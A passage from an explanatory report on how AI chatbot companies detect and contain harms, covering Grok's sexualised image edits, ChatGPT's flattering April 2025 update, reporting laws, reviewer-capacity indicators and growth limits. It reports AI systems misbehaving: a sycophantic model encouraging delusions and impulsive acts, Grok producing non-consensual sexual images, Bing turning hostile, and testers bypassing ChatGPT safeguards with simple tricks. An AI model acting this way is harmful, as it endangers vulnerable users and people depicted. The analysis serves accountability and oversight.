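The times to detect make both companies look quicker to notice problems than they were. OpenAI's testers had doubts before the launch, and Musk joined in the Grok trend on the day it took off. The technology site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women on request. The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December, according to Computer Weekly, and X could have done the same with its own data as the posts came in. Neither X nor xAI answered the Times's questions, so the public learned the scale of the problem from outsiders.

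More reviewers would have done little to shorten any of these times. The delays came from people who knew about a problem and didn't act on it, perhaps partly because the same features were making the products more popular. ChatGPT's new version brought people back more often. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

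Calling the Grok case an incident may be too generous. Vergnolle argues that xAI deliberately removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. If so, a better procedure would not have helped much, because Musk, who had the most authority to stop the feature, was promoting it. Musk said on 14 January that Grok refuses illegal requests and that the company immediately fixes the bug when a hacked prompt gets past it. But most of the requests needed only a few plain words and no hacking.

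### A procedure for withdrawing a feature

A company that wants to stop the harm has to decide in advance how bad a problem must be before it acts, and how quickly it will act. The levels below are one possible scheme, with illustrative time limits.

| Severity | Example | First action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An image tool makes sexual images of children | Switch the tool off, then investigate | 1 hour |
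| 2 | An update encourages delusions or impulsive acts | Restore a safer version | 12 hours |
| 3 | The chatbot gives an outdated helpline number in one country | Correct the number | 1 day |
| 4 | The chatbot refuses harmless medical questions in one language | Fix it in the next update | 2 weeks |

The level should depend on the worst plausible harm and the number of people exposed. It is safer to start a level too high and lower it later than to wait for confirmed injuries, which would mean nearly every incident started at level 4. In its first days, the April update looked like an embarrassment over cereal cafes, and the Times found the hospitalisations and deaths linked to ChatGPT that year only much later.

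One person on duty needs the authority to withdraw a feature without asking whoever runs the product. Managers can reverse the decision in the morning if it was wrong. At the rate the Times estimated, withdrawing Grok's image editing for six hours would have prevented about 50,000 sexualised images of women, while a false alarm would only have left users without the feature for that time.

Engineers can withdraw a feature quickly only if they have practised. They should keep an earlier version of the model ready to run at full scale and rehearse switching to it, so that the switch takes less than the 24 hours OpenAI needed. In the meantime, changing the system prompt can reduce the harm. Before restoring the old version, they should test it for the fault they have just found. Such a test would probably have warned OpenAI about its March model. They also need a list of every place where the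 feature runs. Grok's image tools were available through its X account, other parts of X, an app and a website, and X's restrictions covered only some of these.

After a company withdraws a model, it has to preserve the evidence, including the model itself, its prompts, the test results, a sample of its outputs, and staff messages approving or opposing the launch. Such records would show whether anyone at OpenAI had warned of sycophancy by name. Illegal images need secure storage for the police, separate from ordinary logs.

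The people harmed may not know what happened to them. When Grok altered a photo in reply to someone's post, X knew whose post it was and could have told that person, removed the image and offered a way to report copies. One woman had to write publicly on 5 January, "Immediately delete this." After a fault like ChatGPT's, the company could add a notice to the affected conversations saying that the model had been too agreeable and that the user should not rely on its encouragement. Someone who has just quit a job or stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's advice needs to hear this within days.

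In the last step, the company reviews what would have shortened each of the four times and assigns every fix an owner and a deadline. A promise like OpenAI's to test for sycophancy is hard for outsiders to check if it has no deadline.

### Responding as the number of users grows

Unlike case review, incident response involves work that hardly depends on the number of users. Restoring an old model takes roughly the same number of engineers whether 100 million people use the product or a billion. A company might staff three positions around the clock: a response lead, an engineer who can switch versions and a safety specialist. At five or six people per position, it would need at most 18 people, who would cost $1.8 million a year at the $100,000 each assumed earlier. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, too few to staff even one position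 around the clock. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

The harm, on the other hand, does grow with use:

people harmed = users exposed × share harmed per day × days until containment

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when the April update came out, and the flawed version was in use for about five days. With 1.2 billion users, OpenAI would have to contain the same fault in about two days to keep the number of people harmed from rising. If a company's users double, it has to halve its response time to prevent such an increase, unless it catches more faults before launch or releases new versions to a few users first.

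Software can save the most time because it can act without waiting for a manager. A company could have a classifier check 1,000 of its image tool's outputs every hour and switch the tool off if more than 2% were sexualised pictures of real people. Grok's share was 41%, so it would have exceeded that limit within the first hour. The software will sometimes turn the tool off by mistake, and pranksters could trigger a shutdown by flooding the tool with forbidden requests, so a person should be able to turn it back on quickly.

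An automatic stop would not have caught the sycophantic update, because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to trigger it and the measures it did have were improving. Companies should therefore add a new automatic check after each incident. Catching the first case of each kind will still depend on people who notice that something feels wrong and have enough authority that others listen.

A partial shutdown makes it easier to act early because the company loses less. X could have blocked Grok from editing photos of people while still letting users generate landscapes and ask questions. A company can also switch a feature off in one country, for teenagers, or in conversations beyond a certain length, where safeguards tend to weaken. But the restriction has to block the harmful use itself. Charging for Grok's image editing didn't do that, because paying users could still make abusive images.

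### What companies have to report

Three recent laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

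| | Deadline | ChatGPT update | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, AI Act and code | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Covered if it led to a death or serious harm to health | Probably covered, if the model is capable enough to fall under the rule |

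None of these duties applied in April 2025, so the last two columns show how each law would treat such an incident today. New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but neither law covers most consumer harms. California's covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a model escaping its developer's control. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's law now uses much the same definitions.

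A chatbot could therefore encourage 60 people to kill themselves over a year without its maker having to report anything under either law, because the deaths would not be a single incident and encouraging suicide is not on the list. The maker wouldn't have to report millions of sexualised images either, or fraud against thousands of customers, unless the model committed the fraud without meaningful human oversight and one incident caused losses of more than $1 billion. The legislators were aiming at disasters, which makes some sense, since an office that received a report of every bad update might miss the one about a weapon. But this leaves the harms that consumer chatbots have actually caused to other laws. The federal Take It Down Act, for instance, makes platforms remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it applies to one image at a time and may not cover a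 picture of someone in a bikini.

The European definition is much broader. It includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could well cover sexual images made without consent. But the European deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, and the American deadlines also depend on what the company knows. In early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so under such a rule it could have gone months without reporting a death and still met the deadline.

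## Signs that safety operations are falling behind

Deaths, lawsuits and newspaper investigations are lagging indicators, because they appear only after safety operations have failed. Leading indicators worsen before the harm becomes visible. A company that needs four months to hire and train a reviewer needs a warning at least four months before its team is overwhelmed. Some measures can provide that warning, but most of them can also look good while the work is going badly.

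### Eleven indicators and how they mislead

In the table, a grave case is one in which somebody's life or safety may be at risk.

| Indicator | Formula | What a bad reading suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Growth gap | (1 + monthly growth of flags) ÷ (1 + monthly growth of review hours) − 1 | Work is outgrowing the team, even if the team is still coping |
| Utilisation | Review hours needed ÷ review hours available | The team has little slack for a busy day |
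| 95th-percentile wait | The time within which reviewers open 95% of grave cases, counted from the flag | Some grave cases wait far longer than most |
| Closed unreviewed | Flags closed without a reading by a person or a tested model ÷ all flags closed | The company is clearing its backlog by ignoring it |
| Threshold relief | 1 − (flags at the new threshold ÷ flags at the old one, on the same traffic) | The company has hidden part of its load |
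| Missed harm | Harmful conversations in a random sample of unflagged ones ÷ sample size | Classifiers are missing real cases |
| Language coverage | Traffic in languages with tested classifiers and fluent reviewers ÷ all traffic | Users are arriving whom nobody at the company can understand |
| Reversals | Decisions overturned ÷ decisions appealed or read a second time | Reviewers are rushed or badly trained |
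| Returning users | Banned users found on new accounts ÷ users banned | Bans do not keep dangerous people out |
| Turnover | Reviewers who left in a year ÷ average number employed | The team is losing experience as well as hours |
| Outside discovery | Incidents the company first heard of from outsiders ÷ all incidents | The company is looking in the wrong places |

The growth gap can change because the company has changed what it looks for. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives 947 reports for the first half of 2024 and 75,027 for the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise. The number of users grew far more slowly, so most of the rise must have come from better detection or new features. Whatever the cause, anyone who had to check those reports needed more hours. A misleadingly small gap is more dangerous than a misleadingly large one. If a classifier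 works badly in a fast-growing language, flags grow slowly even as traffic rises, so the company should also compare review hours with traffic.

A manager can lower utilisation by hurrying reviewers instead of hiring more. If the average review falls from ten minutes to eight, utilisation drops from 95% to 76%. The company should track minutes per review as well as utilisation.

The 95th-percentile wait can leave out the worst cases, because a case that nobody has started reviewing doesn't have a final waiting time yet. If a company calculates the figure from closed cases alone, the figure will improve when reviewers neglect the oldest open cases. The calculation should also include the current age of every open case.

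Closing flagged conversations without human review is a bad sign only if no competent model has reviewed them either. A reasoning model's review can count if the company has tested the model on flagged conversations.

The company can measure threshold relief by continuing to run the old threshold on a small share of traffic after raising it. In the earlier example of layered review, moving from the normal threshold to the high one removed 89% of the flags and quadrupled the number of missed threats. The number of flags can also fall because the classifier has improved, so engineers should record why they made each change and whether the backlog influenced it.

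Random samples of unflagged conversations are the best check on the classifiers, but they are poor at detecting rare harms. If reviewers read n conversations and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case 95% of the time. Finding no violent threats among 20,000 users would be consistent with up to about 180,000 people making threats among 1.2 billion.

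In a document for its 2024 DSA report, OpenAI describes investigators monitoring particular services for particular kinds of harm, such as fraud. This is a good way to find fraud, but it can't replace random sampling, which can also reveal problems that nobody had thought of.

Language coverage figures can mislead if a language with only one reviewer counts as covered. A stricter definition would require six reviewers per language, the number needed to staff one position around the clock.

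Reversals on appeal depend on who appeals. The company can measure errors more fairly by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

The count of banned users who return includes only those the company catches. A rise may mean that detection has improved, and a low figure may mean that it misses most of them, as it missed the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account. Staff can test detection by getting their own accounts banned and then trying to return.

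High turnover reduces a team's working hours before the loss of experience becomes noticeable. If 40 people a year leave a team of 100 and each replacement takes four months to hire and train, about 13 posts are empty or filled by trainees at any time. Low turnover is less informative, since reviewers may stay in a bad job because they can't find another. The company also has to include its contractors' staff in the turnover figure.

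The share of incidents discovered by outsiders is based on a handful of cases a year, so one more or fewer can change it a lot. A company that pays researchers to report faults will also have a higher share than one that ignores them. The measure registers an incident only after it has happened, but it is an early sign of the next one, because whatever prevented the company from noticing the first is probably still there.

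### An example with five months' warning

Suppose a team is at 75% utilisation, its load grows by 10% a month and its capacity by 4%. The growth gap is 1.10 ÷ 1.04 − 1, or 5.8%, so utilisation rises by that proportion every month. It reaches 100% after t months, where

t = ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.04) = 5.1

The team therefore has about five months. To see what a manager would notice in that time, suppose 100 reviewers on duty share the English queue and one reviewer covers each of 11 other languages. Every queue is equally busy, and reviews take ten minutes on average. The waits come from the queueing model used earlier to explain why waits grow before a team reaches capacity.

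| Month | Utilisation | Median wait | 95th-percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | Under 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| 1 | 79% | Under 1 minute | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 84% | Under 1 minute | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 89% | Under 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 94% | Under 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The median wait hardly changes because 90% of flags are in English, and a team of 100 usually has someone free. The long waits are in the other 11 languages. In each of these, the 95th percentile wait rises from under two hours to about eight, so the company should calculate it separately for each language.

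Even the 95th percentile gives a late warning. New reviewers take four months to be ready, so to have them in time the company has to start hiring in month 1, when the figure is only 22 minutes. A manager who waits until it passes an hour will start hiring during the fourth month, and the new reviewers will be ready in the eighth, when the load is about 13% above capacity.

The growth gap gives the warning in the first month, but small errors can change the forecast considerably. If load grows by 8% a month, the team has seven and a half months instead of five, and at 12% it has less than four. A three-month average would be safer than one month's growth, which is too noisy to rely on. A company with an uncertain forecast should plan for the shorter time, because hiring reviewers early costs a few months' wages.

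### Would the indicators have warned?

The failures described so far offer a rough test.

| Failure | Indicator that could have warned | How early | Was anyone collecting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Myanmar | Language coverage, growth gap | Three years before the violence of August 2017 for coverage, about 20 months for the gap | Apparently not |
| ChatGPT users in psychological distress, 2025 | Missed harm | Perhaps months | No |
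| Adam Raine's suicide | Flags closed or left unreviewed | Months, according to the lawsuit | Software recorded the flags; whether anyone tracked unread ones is unknown |
| ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025 | None of the 11 before launch | None | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy |
| Tumbler Ridge | Second readings, returning users | Up to eight months | OpenAI has not said |
| Grok's images | Random samples of its output, outside discovery | Hours into the surge for samples, seven months before it for outside discovery | Outsiders did; X has not said whether it did |

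Facebook could have seen by 2014 that it lacked Burmese-speaking reviewers. But the growth gap would have revealed a problem only if the company had compared reviewers with users. A gap calculated from user reports might have looked fine, because the system's false notices had probably discouraged people from reporting.

A random sample might have revealed the distress among ChatGPT users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, and at that rate a sample of 20,000 would include about 14 of them. But the rate may have been lower before the flattering versions of the model were released, and a reviewer looking for fraud might not have recognized distress in a user who claimed to have discovered the secrets of the universe.

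OpenAI had another warning from its study with MIT, which had linked heavy use to worse mental and social outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and lacked rigor, and the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. The idea was dropped and revived only months later, after reports of how badly some users had fared. The objection to the study was reasonable, but weak evidence should have been enough to justify a break reminder, which takes little work to add and is easy to reverse. An indicator is of little use unless the company has agreed in advance how it will respond to a bad result.

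The Raine case points to a different fault. According to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April 2025. If that is right, the software detected the risk, but the flags led to no action. A weekly count of unopened serious flags would have revealed this, probably across many users at once.

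None of the 11 indicators would have stopped the April update, because they measure how a company handles harmful conversations and the fault was in the model. Most of them would also have shown no problem before Tumbler Ridge. Reviewing decisions against a referral a second time might have helped. Counting how often managers overrule staff who want to call the police might have helped too, because Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts* cites reports that leaders did not always act on such requests.

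Hindsight makes warning signs look easier to spot than they were. Suppose each of the 11 indicators has a 10% chance of looking bad in any month by chance alone. If they vary independently, at least one will look bad in 69% of months. Anyone investigating a disaster can then find a warning sign in the records, whether or not it was related to the disaster. The table also includes only failures, and an indicator that looked bad in Myanmar would probably have looked bad in some countries where nothing terrible happened.

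False alarms are tolerable when the company responds by hiring a few more Burmese speakers, but they matter much more if it responds by no longer accepting new users. A company can find out how often its indicators give false alarms by setting the danger levels in advance and recording every alarm, including those that came to nothing.

### What outsiders can see

Almost none of these figures are public for any chatbot. The Pulitzer Center's description of an OpenAI team that "cannot keep up" suggests utilisation above 100%, but OpenAI has not published how many hours its reviewers work or how many flags they receive. OpenAI does publish counts of child-exploitation reports and data requests, which show how fast those two kinds of work are growing but not whether staffing has kept up.

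OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 includes a relevant measure, the time the company takes to act on notices about content in the EU. However, the calculation method described in its cover letter could hide a serious delay.

The company calculates the median for a whole category, such as the protection of minors, by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, a second has five with a median of two hours, and a third has three with a median of one hour. The published median for the category would be two hours, although at least half of the 10,000 notices took 100 hours or more.

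A median of "0 Hours" in the report can mean anything from one to 30 minutes. That is quick for most complaints, but a reader cannot tell whether the company would meet a 15-minute limit for an imminent attack. Where a category had only one notice, the report gives "N/A". The Commission's template is partly responsible, because it asks for medians in hours. Even an exact median would not show how long the slowest cases took, as the worked example illustrates.

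The counts are also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's reviewers are keeping up. OpenAI may take several actions over one piece of content, such as removing it and closing the account, and it counts each one. It also records warnings to users as suspensions of service, so a rise in suspensions could mean that it sent more warnings. It lists notices under the category the person complaining chose, even when it decided that the content broke a different rule. OpenAI discloses all of this, which is more than many companies do.

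Stricter reporting duties came long after ChatGPT had enough EU users to trigger them. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, according to Euronews (2025), well over the 45 million threshold for the strictest rules. The Commission was still assessing that number the following spring, according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, and designated ChatGPT months later. The first report on moderators' languages will therefore come about 16 months after OpenAI published its figure.

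Outsiders can learn more by testing the service themselves, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that estimated the number of sexualised Grok images, did in September 2025. Its researchers used a 13-year-old's account to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT, then watched the inbox for two weeks. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the only reply, which came after seven days and did not identify the report it was answering. Twenty reports from one account are a small test, and OpenAI may have read some of the others without replying, though the sender had no way to know.

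Repeating a test also shows whether a company has fixed a fault. ChatGPT's alerts to parents are simple to check, because a parent either gets one or doesn't. Common Sense Media found in August 2026 that these alerts often failed. In November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), researchers posing as children in crisis found that parents received no alert in almost all cases. They also judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, or 82% when they used simple tricks to get around its safeguards. The researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so neither percentage is an estimate of what ordinary teenagers see.

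Outsiders can randomly sample an AI product's output only where that output is public. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) could estimate a rate of 190 sexualised images a minute because Grok was posting them on X. Nobody outside OpenAI can sample private ChatGPT conversations this way, so the public has to rely on the company for the most valuable of the 11 measures.

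### How reliable the European data are

Social platforms have had to publish far more than chatbot companies, and their reports show what OpenAI's might look like. Platforms also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the reports and the database now use the same categories, so researchers can check one against the other.

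In May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for eight large platforms, using 630 million records from the second half of 2025, and found problems at all eight. The two sources should give the same total for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. Facebook's totals were within about 7% of each other. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database held 170,000. X reported 21 million, and the database held none.

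Many records also arrived late. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay between making a decision and recording it in the database was 31 days. TikTok's median delay was nearly 18 days, and it sent no records on 36 days. These delays were in reporting decisions, so a platform could have them and still remove harmful posts promptly. But an outsider checking the database for early signs of trouble at X would typically have seen decisions about a month after X made them.

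Some of the published figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported that its automated systems had a recall of 0.15% on users' content and 99.96% on advertisements. The first figure would mean that the systems missed more than 99% of violations, so YouTube probably calculated something else. It also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. X reported that people made nearly all the decisions it recorded in the database. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because most of the decisions came on the day the content appeared.

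The common format has at least made such mistakes easier to find, and companies can correct them. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), for example, replaced the original after less than five weeks. The independent audits that the DSA requires have found related weaknesses. The accounting firm KPMG compared these audits and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on how platforms tell people the outcome of their notices and how to challenge it.

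Correct figures can still mislead if they combine different kinds of harm. Platforms must give priority to notices from Point de Contact, a French association, which found that platforms removed 97% of the illegal content it reported in 2025. The rate was only 64% for intimate images shared without consent, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026).

### What reversals reveal

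Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, though its rulings aren't binding. From April 2025 to March 2026, it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
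| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) |
| YouTube | Not given | 121 of 227 (53%) |

The results were worse for some kinds of content. The centre disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, including 83% of TikTok's. The figure was 75% for violence and crime, but 31% for misinformation.

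These rates and the 99.2% accuracy that TikTok (2025) claimed for the first half of 2025 could both be right, despite the apparent conflict. TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in that period, so even an error rate of 0.8% would mean about 220,000 wrongful removals, far more than the 41 that the centre overturned.

Appealed cases are far from a random sample. More than 1,000 of the disputes over content left up came from just three organisations that campaign against hatred and abuse. They choose posts they believe break the rules, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall rate for content left up would fall from 63% to roughly 58%. The rate was 84% for a Slovak group and 64% for a Polish one. The centre notes that most of the Slovak posts had escaped automated filters or had never been assessed by platforms. That would be consistent with weaker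 coverage of a smaller language, but the Slovak group may instead have picked clearer cases.

Platforms also affect which cases the centre can judge. In 7,378 further cases, 72% of all decisions, the platform did not supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these rulings as errors would give a badly misleading reversal rate of 88%. Most of the default rulings concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Across all platforms, the centre overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could judge.

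The trend in reversals could still be a useful indicator if the mix of cases stayed the same, but the mix is changing quickly. The centre began accepting disputes over fraud in December 2025, and by March 2026 they were its largest category. It has decided 45 cases about scams that platforms left up, and overturned the platform's decision in 80% of them. As it decides more of these cases, the overall reversal rate could rise without any platform getting worse. The centre also takes 65 days on average to decide a case, so if platforms did get worse, the change would take months to appear.

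### Which indicators deserve the most attention

For a company, missed harm in random samples should come first. It is the only one of the 11 signs designed to find harm that the company isn't already looking for, and the company can't improve it by hurrying reviewers or raising thresholds. The growth gap is second because it gives the earliest warning and uses figures a company should already have. Language coverage is third because it would have given years of warning in Myanmar, where company-wide averages would have shown nothing.

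The 95th-percentile wait ranks fourth because it gives late warning but measures the delay that a person in danger faces. Flags closed unreviewed rank fifth and threshold relief sixth. They matter mainly because a company can make its waits and utilisation look excellent by ignoring flags or no longer raising them. Reversals rank seventh if they come from blind second readings of a random sample, and lower if they come only from appeals.

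Utilisation ranks eighth. A company needs it to plan hiring, but the average hides weak teams, and shorter reviews make the figure look better. Outside discovery is ninth because incidents are too few to show a trend, although a company should worry if it hears about two in a row from journalists. Returning users rank tenth until the company has tested how many of them it fails to detect. Turnover is last because people leave for many reasons and the lost hours already show up in utilisation.

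Outsiders would have to rank these signs differently because they cannot see most of the figures. Their best evidence comes from tests they run themselves, followed by problems discovered outside the company and decisions reversed on appeal. If OpenAI's first Community Safety Report could include only two new numbers, the rate of harm in a random sample of unflagged conversations and the 95th-percentile wait for grave cases would be more informative than another count of referrals.

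## Limiting growth until safety work catches up

When the indicators worsen and the next reviewers won't arrive for four months, a company can keep up only by reducing the work. The team in the last worked example reached 94% utilisation in its fourth month. If the company stopped all growth then and kept adding 4% to its capacity each month, utilisation would take about four months to fall back to 80%. Reaching 80% immediately would require a 15% cut in the load. Closing sign-ups therefore mainly stops the problem from getting worse, while limits on existing users can reduce the load within days.

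### Ways to slow down

In a staged release, a few users get a new feature first. OpenAI demonstrated a more lifelike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024 and planned to let a small group of subscribers try it in late June. It postponed the trial by a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. Subscribers in most countries got the voice in September, and those in the EU in October. According to OpenAI's account of its safety testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's own voice, and the company then used a classifier to block the imitations.

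Releasing an update first to 1% of ChatGPT's users would still reach 12 million people. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 8,400 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, enough to reveal a change for the worse if someone looks for it. The flattering update of April 2025 also went to a small group first, but OpenAI released it to everyone partly because that group liked it.

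A company can also cap how much people use a feature. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released to testers in February 2023, sometimes became hostile or declared its love for people in long conversations. Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. It said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap prevented the riskiest chats with little effect on most people. Some users complained that the cap had ruined the product. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June.

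Capping how much the heaviest users can chat could achieve the 15% cut in the example. If 5% of users produced 30% of the flags and a cap halved their flags, the load would fall by 15%. The chatbot should still answer someone in crisis who has reached the limit, because cutting them off mid-conversation could do more harm than letting the chat continue.

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in the EU in June 2023, but delayed it after the Irish data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Bard launched there on 13 July, with clearer explanations and more control for users over their data, and Google made it available in more than 40 languages the same day. The delay gave the regulator time to examine privacy, but a company that applied minimum safety conditions to each new language would be unlikely to launch in so many at once.

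WhatsApp substantially reduced forwarding by adding a little friction. After mobs in India killed people over rumours that had spread on the app, WhatsApp began limiting forwarding there in July 2018 to five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019 and later reported that forwarding had fallen by 25%. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and the number of such messages fell by 70%. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, and the limits required no reviewers. These figures measure only forwarding, so they do not establish whether violence fell.

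Chatbot conversations don't spread this way, so a chatbot company would need other kinds of friction, such as a pause before a very long conversation can continue or a phone number check for new accounts. The phone check would also make it harder for banned users to return.

None of these companies said it was waiting for reviewers. The cases show that limits on growth are practical and can work quickly, but they are weaker evidence that a company will impose such limits because its safety team is overloaded.

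### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI took a more drastic step. Its users talk with chatbots that play characters, most of them designed by other users. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. Other families later sued as well.

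On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit gradually falling. They kept other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the restriction took effect on 25 November.

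About 10% of the company's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so the change affected roughly 2 million people. The company had good reason to reduce the hours gradually, because a sudden end could itself harm a teenager who depended on a character. In *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones mentions the anguish that some of the heaviest young users described to The Wall Street Journal.

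The ban's effectiveness depended on how well the company could recognise minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks, although child safety advocates praised the ban. If the checks missed 30% of minors, 600,000 would still be chatting, and the company would treat them as adults. There seems to be no public figure for how many minors got past the checks or how many moved to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

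Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company's blog post, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), refers to legal, regulatory and operational trouble rather than the loss of teenage users. Users also faced tighter limits on free use, many more advertisements and a replacement model that one user called "lobotomized", according to 404 Media. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that turning away a tenth of its users is dangerous for a company, though a rival might still draw that conclusion.

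### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook has used temporary limits more often than most companies. Before the November 2020 US election, it prepared a set of restrictions that staff called "break glass" measures, and in October it stopped recommending political groups. After the vote, as false claims of fraud spread, it gave more weight in its news feed to publishers it scored highly for journalistic quality. The New York Times reported that outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible and highly partisan pages became less visible. When some employees asked to keep the change, executives said it had always been temporary.

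Facebook relaxed many of the measures over the following weeks, then brought some back on 6 January 2021, when a mob attacked the US Capitol. Haugen, who later leaked the Facebook Papers, told the television programme 60 Minutes that the company had put growth ahead of safety. Facebook replied that it had kept the measures it still needed in place into February and had made some permanent, including the one on political groups.

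Nobody knows whether keeping the rest of the measures would have prevented the attack, whose participants also organised on other sites. But Facebook brought the measures back, which suggests that it had ended some of them too early. A limit should end when the indicator that triggered it has recovered, because a set date or a quiet week in the news doesn't show that the danger has passed.

A narrower limit might also have been enough for Facebook. BuzzFeed News published Facebook's internal review of the "Stop the Steal" groups, whose members claimed that the election had been stolen. According to the review, about two-thirds of the members had joined through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. A strict daily limit on invitations would have slowed the groups while affecting very few other users.

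### A sample rule

A company is more likely to act in time if it decides beforehand what will trigger a limit and who will impose it. The numbers in the rule below are only examples.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The 95th-percentile wait for grave cases, from flag to decision, in each language, including cases still open |
| Trigger | More than one hour on any five days out of 14 |
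| Action | Stop promotion and new features in that language, and cap each user at 50 messages a day |
| Owner | The head of safety operations, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the trigger |
| End | Less than 30 minutes every day for 28 days |
| Exception | The chief executive may suspend the rule once, in writing, for up to 14 days, with a copy to the board |

A manager could avoid the cap without breaking the rule by downgrading cases. Suppose 100 grave cases arrive in a language each day and eight of them wait more than an hour. That is 8%, so the day counts towards the trigger. If the manager downgrades four of the eight from grave to serious, only four of the remaining 96 grave cases, or 4.2%, wait too long. The day no longer counts, and the four people whose cases were downgraded may now wait until the following week.

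Raising the classifier's threshold has a similar effect, because some cases never reach the people who would classify them. A manager could also borrow reviewers from another language for a few days to keep the count at four out of 14, or label conversations that mix two languages as English. The company could cancel its advertisements while a phone company kept giving its customers free access. The chief executive could also rewrite the rule the week before it would take effect.

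The best protection is to have someone outside both the product and safety teams, such as an internal auditor, reread a sample of downgraded cases and check every change to the threshold. Changes to the rule should take effect only after a month, and the company should publish how often the chief executive suspended it. The head of safety operations also needs some protection, because a bonus tied to user numbers would give them a reason to find that the trigger was not met.

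Wait times give a late warning, so the company should already have started hiring in response to the growth gap. The cap is for cases where it hired too late or use grew faster than anyone forecast.

### Will companies limit their own growth?

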